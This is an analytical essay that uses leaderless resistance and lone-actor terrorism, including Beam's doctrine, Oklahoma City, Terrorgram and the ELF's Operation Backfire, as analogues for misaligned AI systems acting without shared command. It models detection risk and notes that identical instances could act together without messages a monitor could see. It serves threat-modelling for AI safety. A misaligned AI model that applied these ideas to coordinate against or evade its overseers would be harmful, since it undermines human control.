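# Leaderless resistance and lone-actor terrorism as analogues for misaligned AIs acting without a shared command

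## The trade-off between capability and resilience

Leaderless resistance is a violent campaign by individuals and small groups who share a cause but have no common organisation. They attack a stronger opponent, usually a state, and each decides what to do and when, without orders or direct contact with the others. The American white supremacist Louis Beam popularised the term in a 1983 essay. Simson Garfinkel's 2003 paper *Leaderless resistance today* also lists anti-abortion, environmental and animal-rights activists among those who used the method.

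A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Several such systems might follow one plan under one command, or they might act separately. It is not obvious how much less dangerous they would be without a central command. Violent movements have faced a similar choice, but little published work compares them with misaligned AIs, so most conclusions from the comparison are inferences by analogy, not research findings.

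### Cells, lone actors and shared command

A cell is a small group, or one person, that plans and acts independently. Cells alone do not make a campaign leaderless. The Francs-tireurs et Partisans, an underground army in France during the Second World War, had combat groups of two three-person teams. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) reconstructs the larger structure as three groups to a section, three sections to a company and three companies to a battalion. The capture of one fighter endangered few others, but orders still ran from top to bottom, so the army had a shared command, meaning a centre that can give several actors orders and expect them to obey. Garfinkel reserves "leaderless resistance" for movements that have cells and lack two-way command links of this kind.

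Here, a lone actor is a person who carries out a political attack alone and without direction. Researchers disagree about whether the term should also cover pairs and trios. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, describe a workshop in The Hague where participants were divided on this question. Some argued that peers change how people radicalise, so two plotters are a different phenomenon from one. Others were concerned with detection, and considered only whether the plotters communicate with anyone outside. The workshop's working definition included small cells, mainly to avoid losing cases during data collection, so statistics based on it combine individuals with small cells.

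Lone actors attack alone, but they are not necessarily isolated beforehand. Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019) found in *End of the Lone Wolf* that ties to radical circles, online and offline, were critical to how lone actors acquired and kept both the motive and the ability to attack.

### What isolation costs and what it buys

People who act separately can do less because they cannot pool money, divide up the work or time their attacks to serve a plan. *Localism as Secrecy* (2020), a study of how the Islamic State recruited foreign fighters, describes how pressure from the authorities pushes recruitment into small cells that attract fewer followers in fewer places. These cells withstand disruption better than a hierarchy does, but they threaten one-off attacks, whereas the hierarchy threatened the state's control of a city or region.

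Garfinkel uses Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against an animal-testing company, to show what even loose organisation adds. The group said it had no official members and disclaimed all illegal acts, but somebody ran its websites, passed stolen company documents to volunteers and sent 5,000 British subscribers the times and places of protests. In December 2002, the company's insurer dropped it after a harassment campaign. Garfinkel concludes that the group was a clandestine organisation that presented itself as leaderless, and that it succeeded because of coordination.

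Isolation reduces a movement's capability but protects it against infiltration by informants or undercover officers, because an informant in one cell can betray only that cell. Investigators map a conventional group by following its links of money, training, supplies, recruitment and command. The French colonel Yves Godard used such a map, which his side drew up through informants and torture, to break the Algerian resistance's bombing campaign of 1955 to 1957. Cells that learn of each other only through the news leave almost no links to map. Garfinkel adds that each participant need only act once in a lifetime.

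Isolation also protects against decapitation, the capture or killing of a group's leaders to weaken it. Decapitation seems to work against organisations. Patrick Johnston compared successful and failed assassination attempts on insurgent leaders and found less violence after the successful ones. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *Terrorist Decision-Making*, called this the only cross-national study to test the causal effect properly. Members of a leaderless campaign may admire a particular author, but arresting that author does not cancel any plans or take the writings out of circulation.

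Finally, nobody can negotiate for isolated actors. Garfinkel writes that such a movement has no "off" switch, because a member who comes to prefer peace leaves, while his past deeds and writings continue to attract recruits. This hurts the movement as well as the state, since without a negotiator it cannot trade a ceasefire for a concession. Garfinkel regards adopting leaderless resistance as an admission of failure and a last resort for movements that lack popular support and fear informers.

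### Twenty people

Nobody knows the real numbers behind this trade-off, but an invented example illustrates it. Suppose twenty people each run a 5% risk that the authorities discover them before they can act. If they form one group, and the discovery of any member exposes all the others, the group survives only if all twenty escape notice, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they are strangers, each discovery removes only one person, and on average 19 of the 20 remain undiscovered.

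If each surviving stranger does one unit of harm, the strangers do 19 units on average. To match that, the group has to do 19 ÷ 0.3585, or about 53 units, when it survives. This is 2.65 units for each of its twenty members. Organising therefore increases expected harm only if working together makes each person more than 2.65 times as destructive as a loner. For *n* people with a discovery risk of *p*, the break-even figure is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which rises steeply with both group size and risk.

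| People in the group | Break-even harm per head at 1% risk | At 5% risk | At 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 2.65 | 7.40 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 12.3 | 175 |

If each person has a 5% risk of being caught, and one capture exposes the whole cell, a cell of five has to achieve only 23% more than five people acting alone to make up for the added risk. This may be part of why underground movements split into cells before they give up on organisation altogether.

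The example relies on several assumptions, which bias its result in different directions. It assumes that members and strangers face the same 5% risk of discovery, although members meet and exchange messages, which should make them easier to find. It treats the twenty discoveries as independent. It also assumes that one discovery exposes everyone, which real police work often fails to do. Gutfraind notes that the authorities had caught some of the September 11 plotters before the attacks but did not question them in time to reach the others. Finally, it assumes that a person who would act in a group would act just as readily alone.

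The comparison also uses only average harm, which hides a large difference in spread. The group fails completely 64% of the time, while the chance that all twenty strangers fail is negligible (0.05^20). But some aims need many participants acting at once, and for those the strangers' total harm is zero however many of them survive.

### Formal models of secrecy and efficiency

Mathematicians have studied a more refined version of the problem, in which people are points in a network joined by lines of communication. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, asked which network shape best balances secrecy against efficiency. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes their method, which multiplies an information score by a secrecy score. For a network of *n* members,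 the information score is *n*(*n* − 1) divided by the sum of the distances between all pairs of members, counted in both directions. It reaches 1 when everybody talks directly to everybody else. The secrecy score is the average share of the network that stays hidden after the opponent finds one member, if each of that member's links exposes the person at the other end with probability *p*.

When every member is equally likely to be found, the best structure is either the complete network, in which all members are in touch, or the star, in which everyone talks only to a central person. For twenty people, the complete network scores 1 on information and 0.95(1 − *p*) on secrecy, while the star scores about 0.53 and 0.95 − 0.095*p*. The product of the two scores is the same for both networks at *p* = 0.5. The complete network is better below that value, and the star is better above it. If well-connected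 members are easier to find, rings and wheels with extra links do best.

Twenty strangers would score zero on this measure, which multiplies secrecy by information. No path connects them, so the distance between any two is infinite and the information score is zero, which makes the product zero even if secrecy is perfect. Lindelauf and colleagues considered only connected networks, so their result helps in choosing the shape of an organisation but not in deciding whether to have one.

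Gutfraind's model allows for a network of strangers, in which no members are linked. It adds resilience and efficiency, where Lindelauf and colleagues multiply them, and gives resilience a weight of *r* and efficiency a weight of 1 − *r*. Resilience is the average share of the other members who stay free after one member is captured, when each capture can spread along every link and then onwards. Efficiency is the average of 1 ÷ distance over all pairs, and pairs with no path count as zero. Strangers have perfect resilience and no efficiency, so they score *r*. A complete network in which every capture spreads has no resilience and perfect efficiency, so it scores 1 − *r*. Strangers therefore score higher than this complete network if *r* is above one half, and lower if it is below. In the model, *r* represents how hard it is to rebuild after a collapse.

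Between the extremes, with *r* at 0.51, the best of six designs was a set of stars with some links between them, because the centre of a star keeps distances short and also blocks the spread of captures. With *r* at 0.49, the best networks in several designs became denser once captures spread easily enough, because protection then reduced efficiency too much to be worthwhile. Heavier pressure therefore does not always favour isolation, even in theory, and Gutfraind sees a parallel in non-violent movements that organise openly under severe repression.

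The twenty-person example rests on the harsher assumption that any capture exposes everyone. The 2019 review also reports an estimate for this case. If surveillance detects each link with probability *p*, it will very probably catch fully connected groups of 1 ÷ (2*p*²) members or more. The limit is 50 people when *p* is 10% and between 12 and 13 when *p* is 20%, so doubling the chance of detecting each link cuts the limit to a quarter.

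All these models use distance between members as a proxy for capability, and none includes the number of attacks. Real plotters may not optimise this way. Shapiro cites work by Scott Helfstein and Dominick Wright on six prominent attack networks, whose structure in the run-up to the attacks favoured productivity and cohesion over secrecy.

Shapiro (2013), in *The terrorist's dilemma*, argues that leaders of covert groups need to control their members, but that the means of control endanger secrecy. Leaders delegate to operatives who do not fully share their preferences. Some operatives waste or pocket money, and others damage the cause by their choice of targets. Checking on them takes reports, receipts and meetings, all of which the police can find. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) distinguishes two trade-offs, one between security and financial efficiency and the other between security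 and control over targets.

Terrorist groups accept this trade-off more often than one might expect. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) reviewed 90 memoirs by members of such groups. Of these, 57 described serious conflicts of this kind between leaders and members, 65 described three or more levels of authority, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. In 1986, French police seized a cache of papers from the Basque group ETA and used them in a series of raids. The next year, they caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of its structure.

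The memoirs show that organisations accept risk in exchange for control, but they cannot show whether the exchange was a good one because the sample includes no loners for comparison. The amount of risk an organisation must accept for a given level of control can also change. Marone points to the Provisional IRA, which moved its military operations into cells between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without a large loss of control. Shapiro responds that the group had adopted new organisational techniques and that such innovations are rare, though Marone reasonably questions whether they are.

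### Three meanings of "uncoordinated"

"Uncoordinated" can mean that a set of actors has no commander, that they do not communicate, or that their behaviour is uncorrelated, so that observing one does not help predict what the others will do. The first two do not always occur together. Members of an internet forum of equals communicate without anyone in command, and two combat groups in an underground army may follow the same orders without ever exchanging a message.

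Separate actors can behave in correlated ways without orders or messages because they are alike or face the same situation, as when strangers in a street all open umbrellas when it rains. Their behaviour can therefore remain correlated even after a commander is removed and every channel of communication is cut. Beam relied on this likeness in his essay, expecting cells with a common outlook to react to events in the same way.

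The distinction matters more for AI because instances, the running copies of a model, can be exactly alike. They all have the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, even when they are running at the same time for different users with no channel between them.

The calculation changes if twenty such instances replace the twenty people. If a single test has a 5% chance of catching all of them and otherwise catches none, organised and isolated instances both survive 95% of the time. The break-even figure falls from 2.65 to 1, and isolation no longer makes the instances safer. If the discoveries are instead independent, but the first one leads the developer to find a fault in the shared weights and withdraw every copy, twenty isolated instances have the organised group's 36% chance of survival without its ability to work together. Both cases are extremes, and instances in different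 surroundings would probably fall somewhere between them and the human strangers. Similarity can also help the attackers, because instances that respond to the same event in the same way could act together without a plan, and an opponent who watched for messages between them would find none.

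## Louis Beam's doctrine and the American far right

The phrase "leaderless resistance" comes from the Cold War. The University of Oregon Libraries, in *Ulius L. Amoss papers*, credit it to Ulius Amoss, an American who served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and later founded a private intelligence service. In the 1950s, Amoss worried that Soviet-bloc agents were penetrating the CIA's resistance cells in Eastern Europe. He proposed spreading ideas that would move people there to act on their own, leaving the agents no organisation to penetrate.

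Louis Beam's *Leaderless Resistance* (1992) gives a slightly different history, dating Amoss's first writing on the subject to 17 April 1962 and saying it mainly concerned a communist takeover of the United States. But Amoss had died in November 1961, and the 1962 text was a posthumous reworking of a 1953 piece. The change of setting matters more than the date, because in an occupied country much of the population may already want the government gone, whereas Beam was writing for a fringe movement in a country where most people did not.

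Beam had spent years in organisations by then. According to *Louis Beam*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, he trained Klansmen in guerrilla warfare in Texas until 1981, when court orders closed five of the Klan's paramilitary camps. The Center had brought the case on behalf of Vietnamese fishermen. Beam then joined Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi group in Idaho, and wrote the essay in 1983. A few months later, friends of his there formed the Order, an underground group that robbed banks and armoured cars and murdered a Jewish radio host. The Order had a commander, Robert Mathews, and many of its members soon received long prison sentences.

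In 1987, federal prosecutors charged Beam and 13 others with conspiring to overthrow the government, but a jury acquitted them all the following April. In February 1992, Beam published a revised version of his essay on leaderless resistance in *The Seditionist*, a magazine he had founded. That October, about 160 activists met in Colorado to discuss a siege in which federal agents had killed a white separatist's wife and son. The meeting recommended leaderless resistance, and Beam's essay in particular, according to *Louis Beam*, a profile by the Anti-Defamation League. The meeting helped spread the doctrine, even though the doctrine warned against such gatherings.

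### Beam's argument

Beam starts from the pyramid, his word for any organisation with a leader at the top and a chain of command below. An infiltrator in a pyramid can destroy everything beneath his level and often people above it. Electronic surveillance adds to the danger because it can reveal who gives orders to whom.

Beam then considers cells on the Soviet model, which knew nothing of each other but took direction from one headquarters. The police could break one cell without reaching the rest. He admires this system but thinks his movement could not copy it, because it requires money from the top, outside support and a strong central organisation. The remaining option is the "phantom cell", which has no one directing it or receiving its reports.

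Beam asks how such cells could work together. He answers that people in any movement share an outlook and a philosophy, so they will tend to "react to objective events in the same way", and that newspapers, leaflets and computers keep everyone informed. Each participant has to acquire the necessary skills alone, and then acts when he thinks the time is ripe or follows the example of someone who has already acted.

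The comparison with AI depends on this premise that a shared outlook can replace orders. The premise combines several claims that need not all be true. People can agree about who the enemy is and still choose different targets, or agree about the target while each waits for somebody else to begin. Beam partly concedes this when he writes that the response will "take many variations". Even if people with the same outlook eventually carry out similar attacks, that does not mean they can strike together at a chosen moment.

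Beam's historical evidence is weak. He cites the committees of correspondence, through which American colonists organised against British rule, and says they used remarkably similar tactics without central direction. But by his own account they passed information between committees and between colonies, so they are not evidence that a shared outlook can coordinate groups that do not communicate. The colonists also went on to fight their war with a congress and a regular army, and Beam calls armies the best illustration of the pyramid.

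Beam presents leaderless resistance as a necessity rather than a good way to fight, and he admits that "much could be said against this type of structure."

### What a leaderless campaign cannot do

Garfinkel objects that leaderless resistance leaves no one who can negotiate or call a halt. He also argues that politics requires people to organise and make decisions, and that the doctrine provides for neither. Its followers cannot plan a campaign or build broad support. He expects them to cause steady property damage and occasional deaths without political change. Such a movement could have no members for years and then revive when one or two people come across the old writings.

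News coverage serves as a weak substitute for planning. Sympathisers copy the attacks that get attention and soon forget the others. But the attacks that make news may be quite different from those that would help the cause.

Garfinkel also suspects that Beam rejected leaders partly so that he could become one himself. An admired author can set a movement's aims and name broad classes of target without taking part in any attack, and can claim the protection of free speech. Garfinkel doubts that this protection is complete. An American appeals court had ruled against the people responsible for the "Nuremberg Files", a website that published details of abortion providers, and he takes the decision to mean that inspirational leaders can be sued if their statements amount to a true threat.

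Some far-right leaders also dismissed the doctrine. William Pierce, who built the National Alliance into the largest white supremacist organisation in the country, ran it from the top down. In 2000, he called leaderless resistance "an excuse for losers, cowards, and shirkers", a remark quoted by Three Way Fight (2019), a left-wing blog about the far right. Others, such as Tom Metzger of White Aryan Resistance, promoted the doctrine. Since the movement never agreed on the strategy, an attack by one or two people is not by itself evidence that they were following Beam.

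### Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. He chose the second anniversary of the fire that ended the federal siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas. *The pathological legacy of the Oklahoma City bombing* (Blair, 2015) summarises the official finding that four people had some link to the plot and only two took part in carrying it out. According to the FBI, Terry Nichols, a friend of McVeigh's, helped to build the bomb, and Michael Fortier knew of the plan. On this account, the bombers were a two-man cell that took no orders from anyone.

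The historian Kathleen Belew regards the Oklahoma City bombing as the main example of how the "lone wolf" label hides a real movement. Her 2018 book *Bring the War Home* traces a coalition of Klansmen, neo-Nazis and others that formed in the late 1970s. In *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, she told Wiener that marriages between leading families connected groups that looked separate from outside, and that members attended the same churches and looked after each other's children. After the failed conspiracy trial of 1987–88, she says, the federal government decided to investigate such crimes only as individual acts. She pointed out in Michigan Public's *'Bring The War Home' Shows 'Lone Wolf' Terrorists Are Really Part Of A Pack* (2018) that McVeigh had been involved in the movement for years before the bombing.

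Belew makes a good case that McVeigh was part of a wider social world, but that does not by itself show that someone in it coordinated the attack. She writes that leaderless resistance served to "obscure the coordination" behind the violence. The reviewer for Three Way Fight objects that Beam wanted to make coordination unnecessary, not to hide it. If Belew's reading is right for Oklahoma City, a thorough investigation should have found other planners. The FBI conducted more than 28,000 interviews and followed some 43,000 leads.

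Blair thinks the investigators nonetheless missed people. He points to Elohim City, a religious settlement in Oklahoma where members of several violent groups stayed. In November 1994, Carol Howe, an informant there, told her handler at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) that residents had discussed blowing up a federal building, with Tulsa and Oklahoma City as possible targets. Senior officials disregarded her reports, and the bureau withdrew her a few weeks before the bombing. Its director later said the plot might have been discovered if she had stayed. Howe also believed she had seen McVeigh at the settlement.

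An Oklahoma grand jury concluded in 1998 that the settlement was not connected to the bombing. The lawyer and author Jeffrey Toobin, who worked through the 635 boxes of papers left by McVeigh's defence team, also rejects a wider plot. He told Houston Press that McVeigh's lead lawyer had travelled the world looking for other conspirators while McVeigh kept insisting there were none. The reviewer in SPLC's *New Book About Oklahoma City Bombing Promotes Conspiracy Theories* finds only thin circumstantial evidence for one version of the larger plot, but still sees many signs that "others unknown" took part.

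There may well have been another accomplice or two. Nobody has shown that an organisation ordered the attack, and ADL notes that no evidence links Beam to it. Even if the plot Howe overheard had nothing to do with McVeigh, her reports fit Beam's doctrine poorly, because he told militants to keep apart and the ones she described were living in one settlement and talking about targets in front of an informer.

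McVeigh's attack also tests the shared-outlook premise. He hoped it would set off a revolution, but it did not. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2019) found that it inspired few imitators, and that the next vehicle bombing by a white supremacist came 16 years later, in Oslo. Toobin told Houston Press that McVeigh said to his lawyers, "There's an army out there, but I could just never find it."

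The army was partly real. Belew told Wiener that the movement she studied had a core of 10,000 to 25,000 people who lived their whole lives within it, and another 150,000 or so who went to rallies, bought its newspapers or gave money. They were all exposed to the same event at Waco. If McVeigh and Nichols are counted as the people who responded with a major bombing, they made up 0.02% of the core, using the lowest estimate of its size. This crude calculation leaves out lesser crimes and plots that the police stopped, but it suggests that a shared outlook and grievance are far from enough to make people act alike.

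Toobin's explanation is that extremists in 1995 had trouble finding each other, and that the internet has since removed that obstacle. If he is right, McVeigh lacked the communication that Beam had said his followers could do without.

### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

A series of mass shootings revived interest in the doctrine. Gunmen attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in October 2018, two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and a Walmart in El Paso that August. *Lone Wolf Attacks Prove Louis Beam Was Right About "Leaderless Resistance"* (Fair Observer, 2019) cites the American attacks and the 2015 murder of nine Black worshippers in Charleston as support for Beam, because the FBI had failed to identify the attackers beforehand.

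This is some evidence for Beam's claim about detection. But a list of completed attacks includes only the people the police missed, so it cannot show how often loners escape notice. It also does not show whether the killings helped the cause.

In Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019), J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, treated leaderless resistance as a failed approach that had a second chance because of the internet. He argued that at the time of the El Paso attack, white nationalists were getting more of what they wanted from ordinary politics than they had for decades, and that massacres could only endanger those gains. He thought it was too early to tell whether the attacks would ever amount to a resistance.

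Some attacks that look like the work of a loner have an organisation behind them, so they are not evidence for the doctrine. Garfinkel gives an example from outside the far right. Police believed that the man who assassinated Rabbi Meir Kahane in New York in 1990 had acted alone, although 47 boxes of evidence from his apartment tied him to an international movement that was planning further attacks.

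Observers can also make the opposite mistake and infer contact where there was none. Belew told Wiener that the Charleston gunman, Dylann Roof, had no real-life ties to other activists, but she took the Rhodesian flag on his jacket as a clear sign that he was in communication with them. The flag shows that he knew the movement's symbols, which he could have learned by reading.

Belew says that by 2019 attackers' manifestos had begun to include more and more practical advice for their successors. Berger describes "distributed leadership", in which many people online influence a movement, instead of one or two prominent figures. He considers this harder to combat, though he notes that repeatedly closing a community's forums and forcing its users to move does wear it down.

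A shooting outside an LGBT bar in Bratislava, Slovakia, in October 2022 shows that imitation can inspire an attack without determining its target. The attacker wrote that he had dabbled in all sorts of ideologies until 2019, and the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2022) reports that his antisemitism took shape after that year's attacks in Christchurch and on a synagogue in Poway, California. He followed the example of earlier attackers, much as Beam had imagined. Yet although he had absorbed the movement's ideas, he did not choose the target they seemed to imply. He named Jews and a supposedly Jewish-controlled government as his main enemies, but he attacked gay people.

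### How leaderless was Terrorgram?

The Bratislava attacker was also less isolated than he first appeared. GNET reports that he had regularly visited Terrorgram for three years before the shooting. Terrorgram is a network of channels on the messaging service Telegram whose members promote white supremacist terrorism to hasten the collapse of democratic states. The Terrorgram Collective was an especially influential group within it, as the magazine Searchlight explains in *USA: Hate-spewing Terrorgram channels lose key motivators*.

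Two Americans, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, led the Terrorgram Collective from July 2022 until federal authorities arrested them in September 2024. Courthouse News' *'Terrorgram Collective' leaders indicted on charges of soliciting hate crimes and assassinations* describes the group as a "decentralized online network" in the same sentence that reports the charges against its leaders. The American government designated it a terrorist group in January 2025, according to the ADL. Humber pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison.

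According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*, the group's leader and other members gave attackers technical, inspirational and operational guidance. The department attributes three attacks abroad to people the group had led: an attack in Bratislava that killed two people, an attack at two schools in Aracruz, Brazil, that killed four, and the stabbing of five people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey. It also lists plots against American energy facilities and an attempt to assassinate an Australian official.

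The department describes the attackers and plotters as "inspired and guided" by the group, which blurs the distinction between directed attacks, which an organisation plans or guides, and inspired attacks, which only follow its ideas. The Bratislava attack seems to have elements of both. The attacker had started visiting Terrorgram about three years before Humber and Allison took charge of the Collective, and he struck only about three months after they did. They might have influenced the attack itself, but their leadership cannot explain most of the time he spent in the network.

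Terrorgram therefore falls between Beam's phantom cells and an organisation like the Order. The published charges do not suggest that Humber could order a member to attack and expect obedience, so the group had no shared command in the full sense. But its members talked to each other directly, and a few people at the centre produced guidance and urged particular individuals on. Attackers no longer had to acquire the necessary skills on their own, as Beam had required, and they could easily find like-minded people, which McVeigh had tried and failed to do.

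As a result, the network lost some of the protection that isolation gives. Prosecutors had leaders to charge, and Humber had gone well beyond the role of an author who inspires attacks but stays out of the planning. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports the government's allegation that she continued to coordinate with members and other attackers through letters, phone calls and video calls while she awaited sentencing.

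## The Earth Liberation Front and the informant in its largest cell

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), an environmentalist campaign of sabotage and arson, followed Beam's design more closely than Terrorgram did, so it is a better test of whether isolation protects a movement from informants. *The Threat of Eco-Terrorism* (Jarboe, 2002) traces the ELF to Brighton, England, where members of the radical group Earth First! founded it in 1992 because they refused to give up crime as a tactic when others wanted to join the mainstream. By 1997, people in the United States were carrying out attacks in its name.

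### Three guidelines and a press office

The ELF had no formal membership. Anyone could form a cell, attack something and claim the attack for the ELF if they followed three guidelines on its website. Attacks were meant to inflict financial losses on those who profit from destroying nature, and to teach the public about that destruction. Attackers also had to take every precaution against harming people or other animals.

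*Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* (Joosse, 2007) describes how cells sent their claims of responsibility to two activists, Craig Rosebraugh and Leslie James Pickering, who gave interviews about attacks they said they had not planned. The people who ran the website also denied endorsing or encouraging any of the acts. Rosebraugh told sympathisers that they had "no realistic chance" of joining an existing cell and should start their own. Like Beam, he wanted to limit what a captured cell could give away.

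The press officers were the only visible part of the network, and pressure on them achieved little. Grist reported in 2002 that Rosebraugh's refusal to testify had frustrated congressional efforts to investigate. If the claims of responsibility really reached him anonymously, he may have known little that would have helped investigators.

Jarboe, who headed the FBI's domestic terrorism section, estimated that the ELF and the older Animal Liberation Front (ALF), which works in a similar way, had committed more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996, causing over $43 million in damage. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted only the most serious crimes and found 239 arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010, none of which killed anyone.

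This is better evidence for Beam's shared-outlook premise than anything the far right produced. For 15 years, people who mostly did not know each other kept to the same limit, though nobody could enforce it. They might look slightly more restrained in the record than they were, since an arsonist who had killed somebody would have had good reason not to claim the fire.

The choice of targets is harder to interpret. Private homes, typically in new developments, made up 41% of the ELF's targets and none of the ALF's, while the ALF concentrated on food plants, universities and the fur trade. The target partly determines which group's name attackers use, since someone who has just burned a fur company will naturally claim the attack for the animal movement. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that each movement's ideas led strangers to choose similar targets.

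### A movement with nothing to argue about

Joosse argues that leaderless resistance gave the ELF a second advantage besides secrecy, because a movement without an organisation has no forum for disputes about doctrine. He contrasts the ELF with Earth First!, whose co-founder Dave Foreman had wanted action to come before philosophy. As Earth First! grew, its journal filled with disputes, and the number of readers' letters rose from four to 31 an issue within a few months. Participants at one meeting had 23 proposals to consider at once. The group eventually split into two factions. One tied wilderness to social justice and renounced some kinds of sabotage, partly because they endangered loggers. Foreman's faction cared about biodiversity and accepted any form of direct action, and he left the group.

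ELF cells held no conferences and had no policy to vote on, so a conservative and an anarchist could both burn down building sites without learning that they disagreed about politics. Joosse calls this an "overlapping consensus". It almost reverses Beam's premise of a shared outlook, because Joosse thinks isolation helps most when people share only one narrow aim.

Joosse recognises that this approach has drawbacks. Nobody can tell whether the people using the movement's name believe in the cause, and the name can serve as cover for insurance fraud or thrill-seeking. He also cites researchers who think that debate within a movement tends to restrain its most extreme members. If they are right, avoiding debate removes a restraint on violence.

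Joosse also claims that this openness mobilised a mass of people who could never have worked together. This is less convincing, because he infers it largely from the number of attacks rather than the number of attackers. Chermak and colleagues identified 59 people convicted of the arsons and bombings, and 147 links between a person and an offence. Seven people accounted for 65 of those links, or 44%. This probably overstates the concentration, because repeat offenders have more chances to get caught and the police made an arrest in only about a third of incidents. Still, the figures suggest that a small number of committed people could have carried out many of the attacks that looked like the work of a broad movement.

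They were not typically loners either. Only 5% of the links involved a lone actor, and 79% involved members of informal groups. While 32 of the 59 had a single offence, like Garfinkel's participant who acts once in a lifetime, the most active offenders worked with friends.

### Operation Backfire

The most destructive known cell called itself the Family and was based in Eugene, Oregon. SPLC's *Woman Long Sought in Largest 'Eco-Terror' Case Arrested* attributes to it 20 arsons in five western states between 1996 and 2001. The best-known arson destroyed buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998 and caused $12 million in damage.

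From outside, it is very hard to distinguish many small cells from one busy one, and for years investigators did not know whom they were looking for. In February 2002, Jarboe told Congress that the movements' lack of hierarchy made them unusually difficult to investigate, and he listed three unsolved attacks on federal sites as examples. Leader and Probst (2003), in *The Earth Liberation Front and Environmental Terrorism*, likewise saw "no discernible organizational structure". Prosecutors later attributed two of Jarboe's three examples, fires at wild horse facilities in Oregon in 1997 and California in 2001, to the Family, a single group of acquaintances.

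Arrests in one cell do not seem to have exposed the others. By early 2002, the authorities had arrested a tree-spiking suspect in Indiana, several people linked to the ALF, and teenagers on Long Island who said they had burned houses in sympathy with the ELF. Nothing suggests that any of these arrests led investigators to the Family.

According to MacClellan's *Operation Backfire* (2023), the FBI's Portland office merged seven investigations into one in 2004 and called it Operation Backfire. The breakthrough came when Jacob Ferguson, a member of the cell who had taken part in nearly all of the arsons, became an informant and travelled around the country recording his former comrades. CLDC's *Know Your History* (2025), written by a lawyer who defended one of the accused, says that he approached prosecutors himself and asked for money and a promise that he would not go to jail. She is openly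 hostile to him and to the government, so her account of his motives deserves some caution. Her central claim is that the authorities had spent nearly ten years without any real idea who was responsible, and that there would have been no prosecutions without him.

FBI agents made the first arrests on 7 December 2005. In January 2006, a grand jury in Eugene indicted 11 people on 65 counts, according to the Justice Department's *Eleven Defendants Indicted on Domestic Terrorism Charges* (2006). By then the Family's alleged leader, William Rodgers, had killed himself in an Arizona jail.

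Others soon became informants too. Many defendants faced mandatory minimum sentences of 30 years, and CLDC counts six in the Oregon case who cooperated and four of the original arrestees who refused. One man informed on his girlfriend, who then testified against another woman at trial. In 2007, ten defendants received sentences of 37 to 156 months (roughly 3 to 13 years). Three others were still fugitives, one of whom was still at large when CLDC published its account 20 years after the arrests.

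### Why one informant was enough

Prosecutors had indicted 17 people by 2010, so the Family was close in size to the hypothetical group of twenty whose members are all exposed if one is discovered. It followed the doctrine in taking no outside orders and claiming its attacks anonymously, but it broke the main rule because its members knew one another and remembered who had been at which fire. Ferguson could make his recordings only because he knew whom to visit and they had some reason to talk to him, whereas in a cell of two he could have betrayed only one person.

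Money and staff also mattered. Jane Quimby, a retired FBI agent who worked on the case, told The Intercept (2019) that the investigation had funding and management's support, and she saw the result as proof of what investigators can do with enough resources. But the FBI's counterterrorism staff had been growing for a decade before Ferguson came forward, so the extra resources probably helped most once investigators had a chain of acquaintances to follow.

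The Family's members may have accepted the danger because working together made them more destructive. MacClellan estimates that they caused about $48 million in damage. That is more than Jarboe's estimate for both movements over much the same period, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States* (Deshpande and Ernst, 2012) gives a more cautious total of over $40 million. Even on that figure, 20 arsons, about 3% of the 600 crimes, seem to have caused most of the damage.

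Organisation does not explain all of this, since many of the other crimes were much less ambitious than arson. In August 2003, nearly two years after the Family's last known attack, a single fire attributed to the ELF destroyed an unfinished apartment complex in San Diego. Joosse gives the loss as roughly $50 million, about as much as all the Family's fires combined. The damage from arson can depend more on the value of the target than on the number of people involved.

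The case supports a fairly narrow inference about AI. A misaligned AI that had never been in contact with other misaligned AIs would have no accomplices to identify, so investigators would have to learn about the others another way, for example from a shared origin.

### Did the arrests end the campaign?

Chermak and colleagues count nine arsons and bombings by the two movements in 2002 and 28 in 2003, the highest total of any year. The number declined slowly in 2004 and 2005, fell sharply in 2006, immediately after the first Backfire arrests, and remained low until 2010, when the data end. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, said the operation had dealt the movement "a substantial blow" and should have a dramatic effect on anyone contemplating similar crimes.

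However, the Family set its last known fire in October 2001, and CLDC says the group's attacks had stopped on their own before anyone was arrested. Police therefore cannot have caused the 2006 fall in attacks by removing these arsonists. Attacks peaked after the most destructive known cell had stopped, as the doctrine would predict for a campaign with no centre.

If Backfire did reduce the number of attacks, it must have worked mainly by frightening people who were still free. That is plausible, because the long sentences were widely reported and anybody with an old accomplice now had to wonder whether that accomplice was wearing a recorder. But the decline had begun two years earlier, before any such news, and people may simply have been losing interest.

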